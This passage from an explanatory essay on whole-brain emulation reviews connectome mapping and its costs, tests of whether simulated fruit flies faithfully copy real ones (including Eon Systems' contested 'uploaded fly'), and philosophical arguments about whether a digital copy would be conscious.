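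A map of a fly's brain that includes only about 40 percent of the synapses can still be useful for many purposes. Suppose each synapse had an independent 40 percent chance of being included. A connection made of ten synapses would be missing from the map only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6 to the power 10), while a connection made of a single synapse would be missing 60 percent of the time. The map should therefore show strong connections well and weak ones poorly. It is unknown whether a copy of the brain could do without the weak ones.

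The larval zebrafish is currently the most informative animal, because researchers have recorded the brain activity and imaged the wiring of the same individual. A team from Janelia, Harvard and Google filmed the brain of a six-day-old fish while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then sliced and imaged that brain. Chen (2026), in *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain*, reports that the team can compare activity with wiring for a majority of the fish's neurons. The map is still a draft, and Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* estimates that proofreading will take about 35 person-years in total. The team is sharing successive versions with other laboratories before the map is finished.

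Another fish map includes some of the chemical information that electron microscopy misses. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) combines electron microscopy of a seven-day-old zebrafish with fluorescent labels that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory neurons. More than 40,000 neurons are labelled. This falls far short of measuring the strength of each synapse, but modellers no longer have to guess whether these neurons are excitatory or inhibitory.

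Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The MICrONS consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, for close to 20 hours over six days. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in the map. Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex with about 16,000 identified cells, 104 of which are proofread neurons.

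### Why recording is harder than mapping

Gerry Rubin, a biologist who helped map the fly brain, told NPR (Hamilton, 2026) that to understand how a whole brain works, scientists need to see all its neurons firing at once. Nobody has done this in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at more than 90 percent of the neurons, recorded simultaneously and in enough detail to distinguish single spikes. The zebrafish recordings cover nearly enough neurons but are far too slow to distinguish single spikes. Faster methods capture spikes in about a quarter to a third of the fish's brain, and the published data come from one fish.

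The worm has the fewest neurons, but their activity is hard to record. The worm twists and bends as it crawls, so software loses track of which neuron is which. In flies, air-filled tubes run through the brain and scatter the light used for recording. A recording method that works in one species often fails in another, whereas slicing and imaging brain tissue works in much the same way for all of them.

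Mammals are harder still because their brains are large and opaque. The usual microscopes for this work can image less than a millimetre deep into a mouse's brain. Sampling all 70 million of its neurons 200 times a second would require 14 billion readings a second. The largest recording to date sampled a million neurons twice a second, which is 2 million readings a second, or about 1/7,000 of the required rate. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require more than 17 trillion readings a second.

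Dead tissue is much easier to study because it does not move or need oxygen, and a laboratory can take years to image it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of wiring to keep growing while recordings of large brains stay sparse. They regard this imbalance as one of the field's central problems. To address it, they suggest that researchers record and map small animals thoroughly, learn from them how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and then make the same kind of predictions for large brains that nobody can record in full. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also expects that a human emulation would depend on such inferences.

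For people, the measurement step depends on a method that researchers have not yet demonstrated for a whole brain. Some results are encouraging. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, points to studies that inferred the function of individual neurons from a connectome and knowledge of what the circuit does. She says the challenge is to extend this to a whole brain, because nobody knows what most circuits do or how they do it. Berg and colleagues also found that fly brains have much in common, matching 96.4 percent of the neurons in the male brain to a cell type in the female maps. If neurons of one type behave alike, researchers could measure a few of them and apply the results to the rest.

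But pooling data in this way works best for features that brains share, and Karnofsky's forecast is about copying particular people. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine measurements from many individuals. A generic human emulation would not have Jennifer Doudna's knowledge of biochemistry. It might still matter economically if it could learn, since someone could train it once and copy the result. But building an emulation that can learn would require knowing the brain's rules of learning, which a connectome leaves out.

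### What a mouse brain would cost

Proofreading has long been the most expensive part of making a connectome. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging for a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

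Automated tracing already makes those figures look out of date. In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. Before joining two fragments, it scores whether the result looks like a real neuron and rejects implausible joins. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate would fall to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

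Other laboratories are trying to replace the electron microscope. In expansion microscopy, they soak the tissue in a polymer that swells. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue grows to 20 times its original width, the same microscope can show details originally 10 nanometres across. Fluorescent dyes can then mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue, so the method may also provide some of the missing chemical information. The non-profit E11 Bio is adding protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, which makes it easier to trace.

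Schons gives two estimates of the cost of a first mouse connectome, $100 million in one place and the low hundreds of millions in another. Both are forecasts that assume the new methods will work at a scale nobody has tried. But the cost of reconstructing a neuron has already fallen, from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

At the zebrafish price per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons suggests about $100 billion for a first human connectome, multiplying his estimate for the mouse by a thousand. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so Wellcome's 20 electron microscopes would have to become 60,000, each running for five years. Storing the images at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes, before compression. A human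 map is far out of reach today and would be an expensive industrial project, but no known law of physics rules it out.

### How much detail is enough?

All these prices are based on the assumption that a map of neurons and synapses, perhaps with some labelled proteins, is the right thing to buy. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which someone might try to emulate a brain. The first three are coarse and represent the mind as a set of computational modules, as connected brain regions, and as populations of neurons with average rates of activity. Level 4 represents individual neurons, their spikes and the changing states of their synapses.

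Levels 5 to 11 add more and more chemistry. Level 5 includes the channels in each cell's membrane and the currents through them. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism, and level 7 adds proteins and the activity of genes. Levels 8 and 9 cover how proteins assemble into larger complexes and where those complexes are in the cell. Level 10 represents single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum effects within and between them.

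An emulation can ignore everything below some level of detail only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A digital calculator has it because its designers made sure that small fluctuations have no effect, so someone who knows which voltages in the circuit are high and which are low can predict the display without tracking electrons. Nobody designed the brain this way, but it may still have scale separation, since neurons have to work reliably in a warm, noisy environment where individual molecules come and go. This makes scale separation plausible, but it does not prove that the brain has it or show which details an emulation could ignore.

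At a workshop held by Sandberg and Bostrom, most participants in an informal poll placed the required level of detail somewhere from level 4 to level 6. Two suspected that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. These were guesses by a small group with an interest in the project. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what would be "good enough".

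A straightforward way to find out how much detail an emulation needs is to build emulations of one animal at several levels and see where extra detail stops improving the match. Nobody has been able to do this properly, because nobody has all the necessary data for any one animal. The answer could change the cost enormously. Better versions of today's scans might be enough for level 4, but level 8 would require measuring the states of proteins throughout a whole brain, which no existing method can do.

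### Does a still brain hold its memories?

A scan of a preserved brain captures it after all activity has stopped. If memories depended on continuous activity, as the contents of a computer's working memory depend on constant power, no such scan could recover them.

Surgery provides good evidence that long-term memory doesn't need continuous electrical activity. To repair the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation completely. They first cool the patient, often to below 20 °C, until electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity. They then operate, commonly for half an hour or so, before restoring blood flow and warming the patient. Some patients suffer strokes or lasting problems with thinking, but most wake up as the people they were, with their old memories.

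Scalp electrodes detect the combined activity of large numbers of neurons near the surface, so a few cells deep in the brain might keep firing undetected. More importantly, cooling preserves more than the wiring, including any proteins and chemical gradients that survive an hour in the cold. The patients' recovery shows that memories can outlast a pause in activity, but not that they are stored in the wiring or would survive the chemicals that laboratories use to preserve tissue.

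Experiments on animals give some evidence about how brains store memories. Larval zebrafish gradually stop fleeing from a repeated harmless stimulus, and the long-lasting form of this learning requires them to make new proteins, which suggests that durable memories involve a physical change. In mice, Suthard and colleagues used light to reactivate hippocampal cells that had taken part in forming a fearful memory, and produced patterns of activity like those of natural recall. At least some memories therefore depend on particular cells that researchers can find. But the researchers found these cells by labelling them in living mice, which is much easier than recognising a memory in the anatomy of a dead one.

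Neuroscientists are divided on whether anyone could read memories from a brain's structure. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including both memory specialists and others, for *What are memories made of?* Of these, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories physically consist mainly of changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of those connections. Respondents did not clearly agree on which specific features or scales are critical. Their median estimate was about a 40 percent chance that someone could in principle extract any long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a preserved brain could in theory provide enough information for a whole brain emulation.

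The survey measures opinion, and none of its respondents had seen a memory read from a preserved brain. The gap between the two results is still informative. A neuroscientist can believe that memories are stored in synapses but doubt that a snapshot would reveal how strong those synapses were. Given these answers, it is unreasonable to treat the first step as either established or absurd.

### Reading a memory from a preserved fly

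The most useful measurement would be a blind test of whether researchers can read a memory from a preserved brain. Flies would suit this test well because adults can learn and their brains are small enough to map. A laboratory could train nearly genetically identical flies to avoid one of two odours, chosen by coin toss for each fly. Once the memories were long-lasting, the laboratory would preserve and scan the brains. A second team, which had studied other trained flies but did not know how the coins had landed, would then say from the scans which odour each fly had learned to avoid.

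With ten flies, a team that was guessing would get them all right once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose that, if the structure does contain the memory, a good method identifies it correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance of ten correct answers is then 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35 percent, so the likelihood ratio for a perfect score is about 360. That score would move someone from the survey's median of 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3, to odds of about 240 to 1 that at least some long-term memories can be read from a still brain.

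Such a test may soon be affordable. Schons estimates that, once software does nearly all the proofreading, each additional fly connectome will cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Forty flies, most of them used to work out the method, might then cost about as much as the combined zebrafish recordings and scans, on which researchers have spent more than $10 million since 2019.

Recovering one simple memory from a fly would still be far short of recovering a scientist's training, which presumably involves far more synapses in places nobody could specify in advance. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the team might have had the right data and not known how to read it. But if several teams kept failing even after labelling the proteins that control synapse strength, confidence in the measurement step should fall considerably. Their failure would mean either that preservation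 destroys the memory or that the brain stores it in details nobody can yet measure across a whole brain.

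## How can one tell whether a simulated animal is a faithful copy?

Even a perfect map of a brain would not show whether a program built from it works as the brain does. Fruit flies are currently the best animals for testing this, because neuroscientists have mapped their brains and know what many of the neurons do. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate human brains, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Real flies do all of these things, but programs that are nothing like a fly's brain can do them too.

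### From virtual dust to a moving leg

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that the company's engineers built by joining parts other laboratories had already published. The fly's brain and body run alternately in a loop, exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds.

The loop starts with an event in the virtual world. The program activates neurons that sense touch on the antennae when virtual dust collects on the fly, and taste neurons when the fly touches sugar. Activity then spreads through a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons, wired according to the map of the female fly's brain.

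Next, the program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's engineers picked them by hand because earlier experiments had linked each one to a behaviour. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed and aDN1 starts grooming. For feeding, the program uses MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's tubular mouthpart. Software controllers then convert these signals into movements of a virtual body with 87 joints. The movements change what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

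The controllers, which their developers had already trained to imitate real flies, coordinate the six legs, so the brain model only has to signal "forward" or "left". In a living fly the nerve cord coordinates the legs, but Eon's fly has no nerve cord. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which are enough to predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that good steering in the simulated fly is little evidence about how a living fly turns those signals into movement.

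### The claim and the caveats

In the announcement *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, described the result as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He also acknowledged that his team could not trace the real motor neurons, because the brain map did not include the fly's body, and that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories.

Two days later, Eon published a much longer list of limitations. The model ignores the shapes of neurons and most of their chemistry. It has no hormones or hunger, so the simulated fly would respond to sugar the same way however long it had gone without food. Eon uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each sensation should excite the brain and how strongly each output should move the body. The company calls the activity in the fly's visual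 system somewhat "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does. Eon warns readers not to treat the fly as proof that a brain's structure alone is enough to reproduce everything the animal does.

Most critics objected to the word "uploaded", not to the engineering. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that the virtual body hides the brain model's mistakes. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a normal step. Other critics pointed out that a programmer could replace the brain model with a short script: groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar, and otherwise walk towards the food. Connected to the same controllers, the script would produce much the same video.

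Andregg stood by his claim when a reporter for The Verge put such criticisms to him (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). He conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica, but said that he did not think of uploading as "a binary concept" and that there were "different levels" of it. This is reasonable, and Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success also has levels, but each of their levels sets a standard. An emulation matches a typical member of a species only if it shows the full range of that species' behaviour. Eon's fly has a handful of behaviours and, as the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates told The Verge, it "does not fly". If any model that contains some real wiring counts as a partial upload, the term does not distinguish Eon's fly from the brain model it started with.

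The fly is also not a copy of any particular animal, because its brain, body and visual system come from data on different flies. Philip Shiu, who developed the brain model before becoming Eon's head of engineering, was more cautious than Andregg. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" and suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

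### What the brain model predicted

The best evidence for Eon's approach is a study that predates the video. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of 127,400 fly neurons, with no body and no trained parts, and compared its predictions with living flies.

Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Input from other neurons pushes its voltage up or down, and the voltage drifts back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. A spike that arrives through *n* excitatory synapses adds 0.275*n* millivolts to the input, which then fades over about 5 milliseconds. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, a lone spike raises the voltage by at most 16 percent of that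 amount. A lone spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron, so most neurons fire only when several inputs coincide. Every neuron has the same settings, and the team took all of them from earlier work except the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which they adjusted themselves.

In their largest test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and noted whether MN9 fired. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved.

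| | Proboscis moved in living flies | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95 percent, but predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent, because most neurons have no effect on the proboscis. The likelihood ratio is more informative. The model predicted movement for 10 of the 14 types that caused it (71 percent) and for 1 of the 92 that did not (1.1 percent). A prediction of movement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 66, which makes it strong evidence that a type causes movement.

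Some of the predictions were also surprising. Researchers had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when the fly tasted strong sugar, and living flies behaved this way. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would excite it strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

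Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 percent agreed with the experiments, or 84 percent without the test of 106 types. The first figure is probably the source of Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy", which The Verge's reporter could not interpret. Human Progress quotes an announcement by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross that gives 95 percent, which matches the 101 correct answers out of 106. If these results are the sources, both numbers measure how well a brain model without a body predicted the effects of particular neurons, mostly in feeding, and not how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real fly.

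All the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that a wiring map leaves out. It would be harder to predict a brain from its wiring if constant activity and chemical signals mattered more than they do in these short reflexes.

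### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues set out to show that a simulated fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that it is a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, which the journal eLife published with its reviews in August 2026, they used a worm's nervous system to control a virtual fly.

The team began with a model of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, connected according to the worm's connectome. One artificial neural network fed the fly body's sensations into the worm model, and another converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The team trained these two networks by reinforcement learning, in which the computer tried out movements, scored them by how closely they matched the walking of real flies, and adjusted the networks to raise the score. The worm's wiring stayed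 the same throughout training, and by the end the fly body walked like a real fly.

A worm has no legs, so its connectome is very unlikely to contain instructions for controlling six of them. All the learning took place in the networks around the connectome. Brunton and her colleagues suggest that the worm's neurons acted as a "reservoir", a fixed network that turns its inputs into many different changing signals, which a trained network can then combine. If so, almost any such fixed network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

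The sphinx has high behavioural fidelity to a fly, at least when walking, but no biological fidelity to a fly's brain. The imagined case of a language model trained on a diary illustrated the same distinction, and the sphinx is a working example of it. It bears directly on Eon's claim because, if a worm's connectome can produce fly-like walking, then such walking is weak evidence that a program contains a working copy of a fly's brain.

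Eon's brain model may still contribute something, because the two systems differ. Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body by hand and used controllers that others had trained. One reviewer observed that Eon had disclosed too little for a direct rebuttal, so Brunton's team had to choose its own task and design. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the virtual body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Nobody outside the company can check this until Eon publishes the details.

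All three reviewers thought the warning worthwhile but found the experiment incomplete. Most importantly, the team did not run a control that replaced the worm's connectome with a shuffled version, a random network or some simpler system. Without that comparison, the reservoir explanation remains a guess. Worms crawl and flies walk with rhythmic movements, so the trained network may have used a real biological rhythm. One reviewer suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviour that is not rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. Another asked how much the result depended on the wiring and on the model's settings.

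The third reviewer also asked whether, if the team had put a fly's connectome in the middle and believed in the model, they could have learned from the results that it was meaningless. They could not have learned this from the walking, so they would have needed to look at something else.

Real wiring can still be useful in a trained system. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a network with the structure of the fly connectome to move a virtual fly, and found that it needed less training than networks with other structures. The sphinx lacked such a comparison. The result shows that a fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to move like a fly, but training could still have produced a network that works quite differently from the animal's brain.

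### How much a video should change anyone's mind

The likelihood ratio shows why Eon's video is weak evidence. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a simulated fly is a faithful copy (odds of 1 to 19). Also suppose that a faithful copy would have a 95 percent chance of producing a convincing video, and an unfaithful one, helped by trained controllers, a 90 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so seeing the video should raise that person's probability from 5 percent to about 5.3 percent.

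Suppose the fly passes a test that a faithful copy would pass 80 percent of the time and an unfaithful one only 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 16, so the odds become 16 to 19, and the probability that the fly is a faithful copy rises to about 46 percent. Failing the test would lower it to about 1 percent.

A faithful copy is more likely to produce the good video than to pass the harder test, but the test is better evidence because an unfaithful copy would seldom pass it. The sphinx and the short script are reasons to set the figure as high as 90 percent.

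More videos would hardly help. Even if ten videos were independent, they would raise the probability to only about 8 percent, and they would not be independent, because the same controllers would produce the walking in all of them. A second, independent test as good as the first would raise the probability from 46 to 93 percent.

### Scrambling the wiring

A simple test of whether a connectome matters is to scramble it and run the simulation again. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their model. With the real strengths, sugar-sensing neurons strongly activated MN9 in every run, but they did so in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions. The comparison slightly favours the real strengths, because the team had set the model's one adjustable number so that sugar would activate MN9.

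Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the most thorough test so far. They used a map of the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept the settings of Shiu's model and trained none of the network's connections. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random inputs, searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odour and reached 95 percent of them on average. The team then changed which neurons connected to which, but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether it excited or inhibited others. The rewired flies reached 18 percent of the sources, and a simulated fly that wandered at random reached about 7 percent.

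The team also recorded the leg commands from the successful runs, turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees, and replayed the commands with the senses switched off. The replays reached 2 percent of the sources, while flies that started at the same angle but could sense their surroundings reached 94 percent. So the flies were responding to what they sensed rather than following a fixed routine.

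These results are much better evidence than a video, but the task required little of the brain. The researchers wrote a rule by hand that compared the odour on the fly's left and right and worked out which way to turn. The network supplied only one number, which set how strongly the fly turned towards the odour or away from it. This number averaged 1.41 in intact flies and 0.11 in rewired flies. When the researchers fixed it at 1.44, rewired flies in a test arena reached an average of 2.55 of the 3 sources, up from 0.10. A constant could therefore do most of what the real wiring did for the search. Scrambling a connectome can show that it contributes something, but researchers still need to check how much the task required of it.

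### Damaging the simulation and the animal

A faithful copy should also go wrong in the same way as the original. If modellers predict the effects of damaging particular neurons before anyone has tested them, they cannot adjust the model to fit the results. Shiu and colleagues predicted which types of neuron flies need to extend the proboscis to water. Silencing the neurons confirmed five of six predictions that a type was needed and four of five predictions that a type was not. Nine correct predictions out of eleven is a good result for a model whose neurons are all identical, although all eleven concern one short neural circuit.

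When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours, from their simulation, the simulated flies still walked normally but could not reach any source. When the same number of neurons was removed at random, the flies reached 2.55 of 3 sources on average. The effect of damage in the simulation therefore depends on which neurons are removed. To test fidelity, an experimenter would have to compare these effects with those of the same damage in living flies.

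The simulation did less well on a similar test, which involves activating single neurons. Living flies turn towards the side on which an experimenter activates DNa01 or DNa02, the neurons that Eon uses for steering. With no sensory input, the simulated flies turned away from that side. With some background activity from the senses, they turned the right way when DNa01 was activated on either side, but DNa02 worked only on the right. These neurons seem to steer by reducing existing activity in the legs' motor neurons, and a silent network has none to reduce. Eon's engineers avoided the problem by deciding for themselves that the two neurons would control steering.

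### Looking inside

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a test of emulation should measure how well the model's internal activity corresponds to the animal's, not how well the model performs a task. In the odour experiments, the simulated flies reached 95 percent of the odour sources even though their mushroom body could hardly distinguish one odour from another. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, but in the untrained simulation it activated 68 percent. Different smells activated largely the same cells, and the activity continued after the smell had gone.

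The fault became visible when Minnick and colleagues tried to teach the simulated flies. They added a punishment signal that weakens the output connections of active Kenyon cells, which is how living flies learn to avoid a smell. After six sessions of odour with punishment, the 20 flies turned away from the source and none reached it. Flies that received the punishment without any odour also avoided the source, because their Kenyon cells were active all the time. The avoidance would have looked like learning on video, even though it did not depend on pairing the odour with punishment. The researchers then reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent. After this change, few Kenyon cells fired without an odour, and only flies that had received the odour and punishment together avoided the source.

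The fly's internal compass would make another good test. In a ring of neurons, a patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing and moves around the ring as the fly turns. Modellers have already reproduced this in a simulation of part of the compass circuit. In a faithful copy of the whole brain, the patch should appear without anyone having built the model to produce it, and it should keep matching the virtual fly's direction as the fly walks.

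Some teams have begun to make such comparisons in a simulated body. The journalist 许 (Xu, 2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* on a model from Janelia that researchers presented at a neuroscience conference in November 2026. They connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons showed a pattern of activity similar to that in living flies making the same movements. Matching neural activity is a more demanding test than walking alone, and it would be strongest for patterns that nobody had used to build or train the model.

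### New situations

Within days of the male fly connectome's release in September 2026, programmers had connected it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) reported that one programmer used each frame of the shooting game *Doom* to stimulate sensory neurons and translated the resulting activity into button presses. Whenever the player took damage, his program stimulated two dopamine neurons as a training signal. Another programmer connected the connectome to *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls.

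In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the programmer had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or used training to change the connectome itself, and Mineault concluded that the real wiring was then "beside the point". The article's title refers to a demonstration based on Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its creator said that he had overtrained it on a single track, that it did not work on others, and that it made little use of visual input.

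A new track is an easy and effective test, because a system that has memorised one sequence of movements fails it at once, however impressive the original video was. For a simulated fly, a better test would use situations that real flies also face but that the modellers did not prepare for, such as a missing leg, a gust of wind or two conflicting odours. Real flies do not play *Doom*, so there is no recording of one to compare with the simulated fly's performance.

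New situations matter for the economic forecast as well, even though it requires only that the copy behave like the original. Employers would want a digital scientist to work on problems that nobody had yet solved, so her copiers could not have checked her answers in advance. If the program works as her brain does, there is reason to expect it to handle such problems as she would, but a program that matches her only on the tasks its makers have tried has to be tested further on new ones.

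## Could any observation show that a copy is conscious?

A program could pass every test of fidelity without showing whether it is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that program. If it works as a person's brain does, it will complain of headaches and admire sunsets as she would, whether or not it is conscious. Nobody has proposed an observation of the copy itself that would settle the question. The case that it would be conscious rests mainly on a thought experiment about replacing neurons, and its weakest premise is a claim about how well people know their own experiences.

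### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the standard version in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. Chalmers defends a form of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of. He holds that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation in enough detail. A description of that organisation lists the parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of the other parts. The description is detailed enough once it fixes everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

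This comes close to Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, so if Chalmers is right, a good enough emulation of a conscious brain is conscious too. He argues for it by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, could have exactly the functional organisation of a conscious person and yet feel nothing.
2. Then there is a series of systems between the person and Robot. In each, a chip takes over from one more neuron, with the same inputs and outputs, so the functional organisation never changes.
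3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes all at once or fades gradually.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish all at once, because replacing a single neuron would then extinguish a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump of that kind.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle has faint experiences but sincerely describes them as vivid.
6. It is very unlikely that a rational, conscious being with nothing wrong with its thinking could be so mistaken about its own experience.
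7. So Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers calls the system in the middle Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, though he hears only a distant rumble. He cannot discover his mistake, because his brain goes through the same steps as that of someone who really sees bright red.

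The philosopher John Searle imagined instead that such a patient realises she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies persuasively that her remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done anyway, so nothing in them corresponds to her horror, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips are horrified. Anyone who thinks experience fades should therefore accept that the patient doesn't notice the change.

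Chalmers's second argument concerns copies whose experiences differ in kind from the original's. Suppose a person sees red where her silicon counterpart sees blue. If surgeons replace her brain in ten equal stages, at least one stage must bring a noticeable difference, since ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue. Suppose they instead give her a silicon version of only that tenth of her brain, as a backup circuit with a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, her experience changes but she notices nothing, even while staring at an apple. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to believe in than Joe. He adds that the molecules in everyone's neurons change constantly, so if material mattered, our experiences might already be changing without our noticing. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology could answer that the new molecules, unlike a chip, still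 belong to a living cell.

### Karnofsky's shorter versions

Karnofsky gives two thought experiments of his own in the FAQ on Cold Takes. In the first, someone replaces his neurons one by one with digital devices that send the same signals. He reasons that he would not notice his thoughts becoming less vivid, because noticing could lead him to remark on it, and his behaviour cannot change. Then someone removes the devices from his head and feeds them similar signals directly. The result is a digital Karnofsky who never noticed any loss of consciousness.

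The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that he would not notice a loss. To conclude that there was no loss, he needs Chalmers's sixth premise, which he does not state. He also moves quickly from a network of devices, one for each neuron, to a computer program, where a few processors do the work of all the neurons in turn. Chalmers fills this gap by imagining tiny people who replace the neurons and gradually take on each other's jobs, until one of them does everything with the help of written records. He thinks the system would still have experiences if the pattern of causes survived, even among marks on paper. Many people who accept that chips could replace neurons without loss of experience will hesitate to accept this.

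In the second thought experiment, Karnofsky argues with his digital copy, who insists that he is conscious even after seeing proof that he is running on a computer. Karnofsky asks what rational basis he could have for disagreeing with a reasoner who works just as he does and has access to all the same facts. But if the copy feels nothing, only Karnofsky has an experience to go on, and the two do not have access to the same facts. By saying that they do, Karnofsky assumes that the copy is conscious, which is what the thought experiment is supposed to show.

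His best point starts from the claim that consciousness, whatever it is, must be part of the reason people say they are conscious. The material of his neurons seems to play no part, since chips sending the same signals would produce the same words. If experience depended on the material, people would be describing their experiences correctly only by luck. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a perfect functional copy could feel nothing. It isn't decisive, because different causes can produce the same output, just as a spring and a quartz crystal can make two watches show the same time.

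### Why running the experiment would not help

Suppose surgeons could carry out the replacement. The patient would say that everything looked the same. Because her functional organisation had not changed, the probability of that report would be 1 whether her experience had survived or faded. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the report should not change anyone's odds. The patient's own conviction is no better as evidence, since she would be just as convinced in either case.

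Chalmers recognises the difficulty and writes that "there is no point performing the experiment". He then says that it would leave him more convinced, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. These remarks are inconsistent, even if the result would be persuasive to watch.

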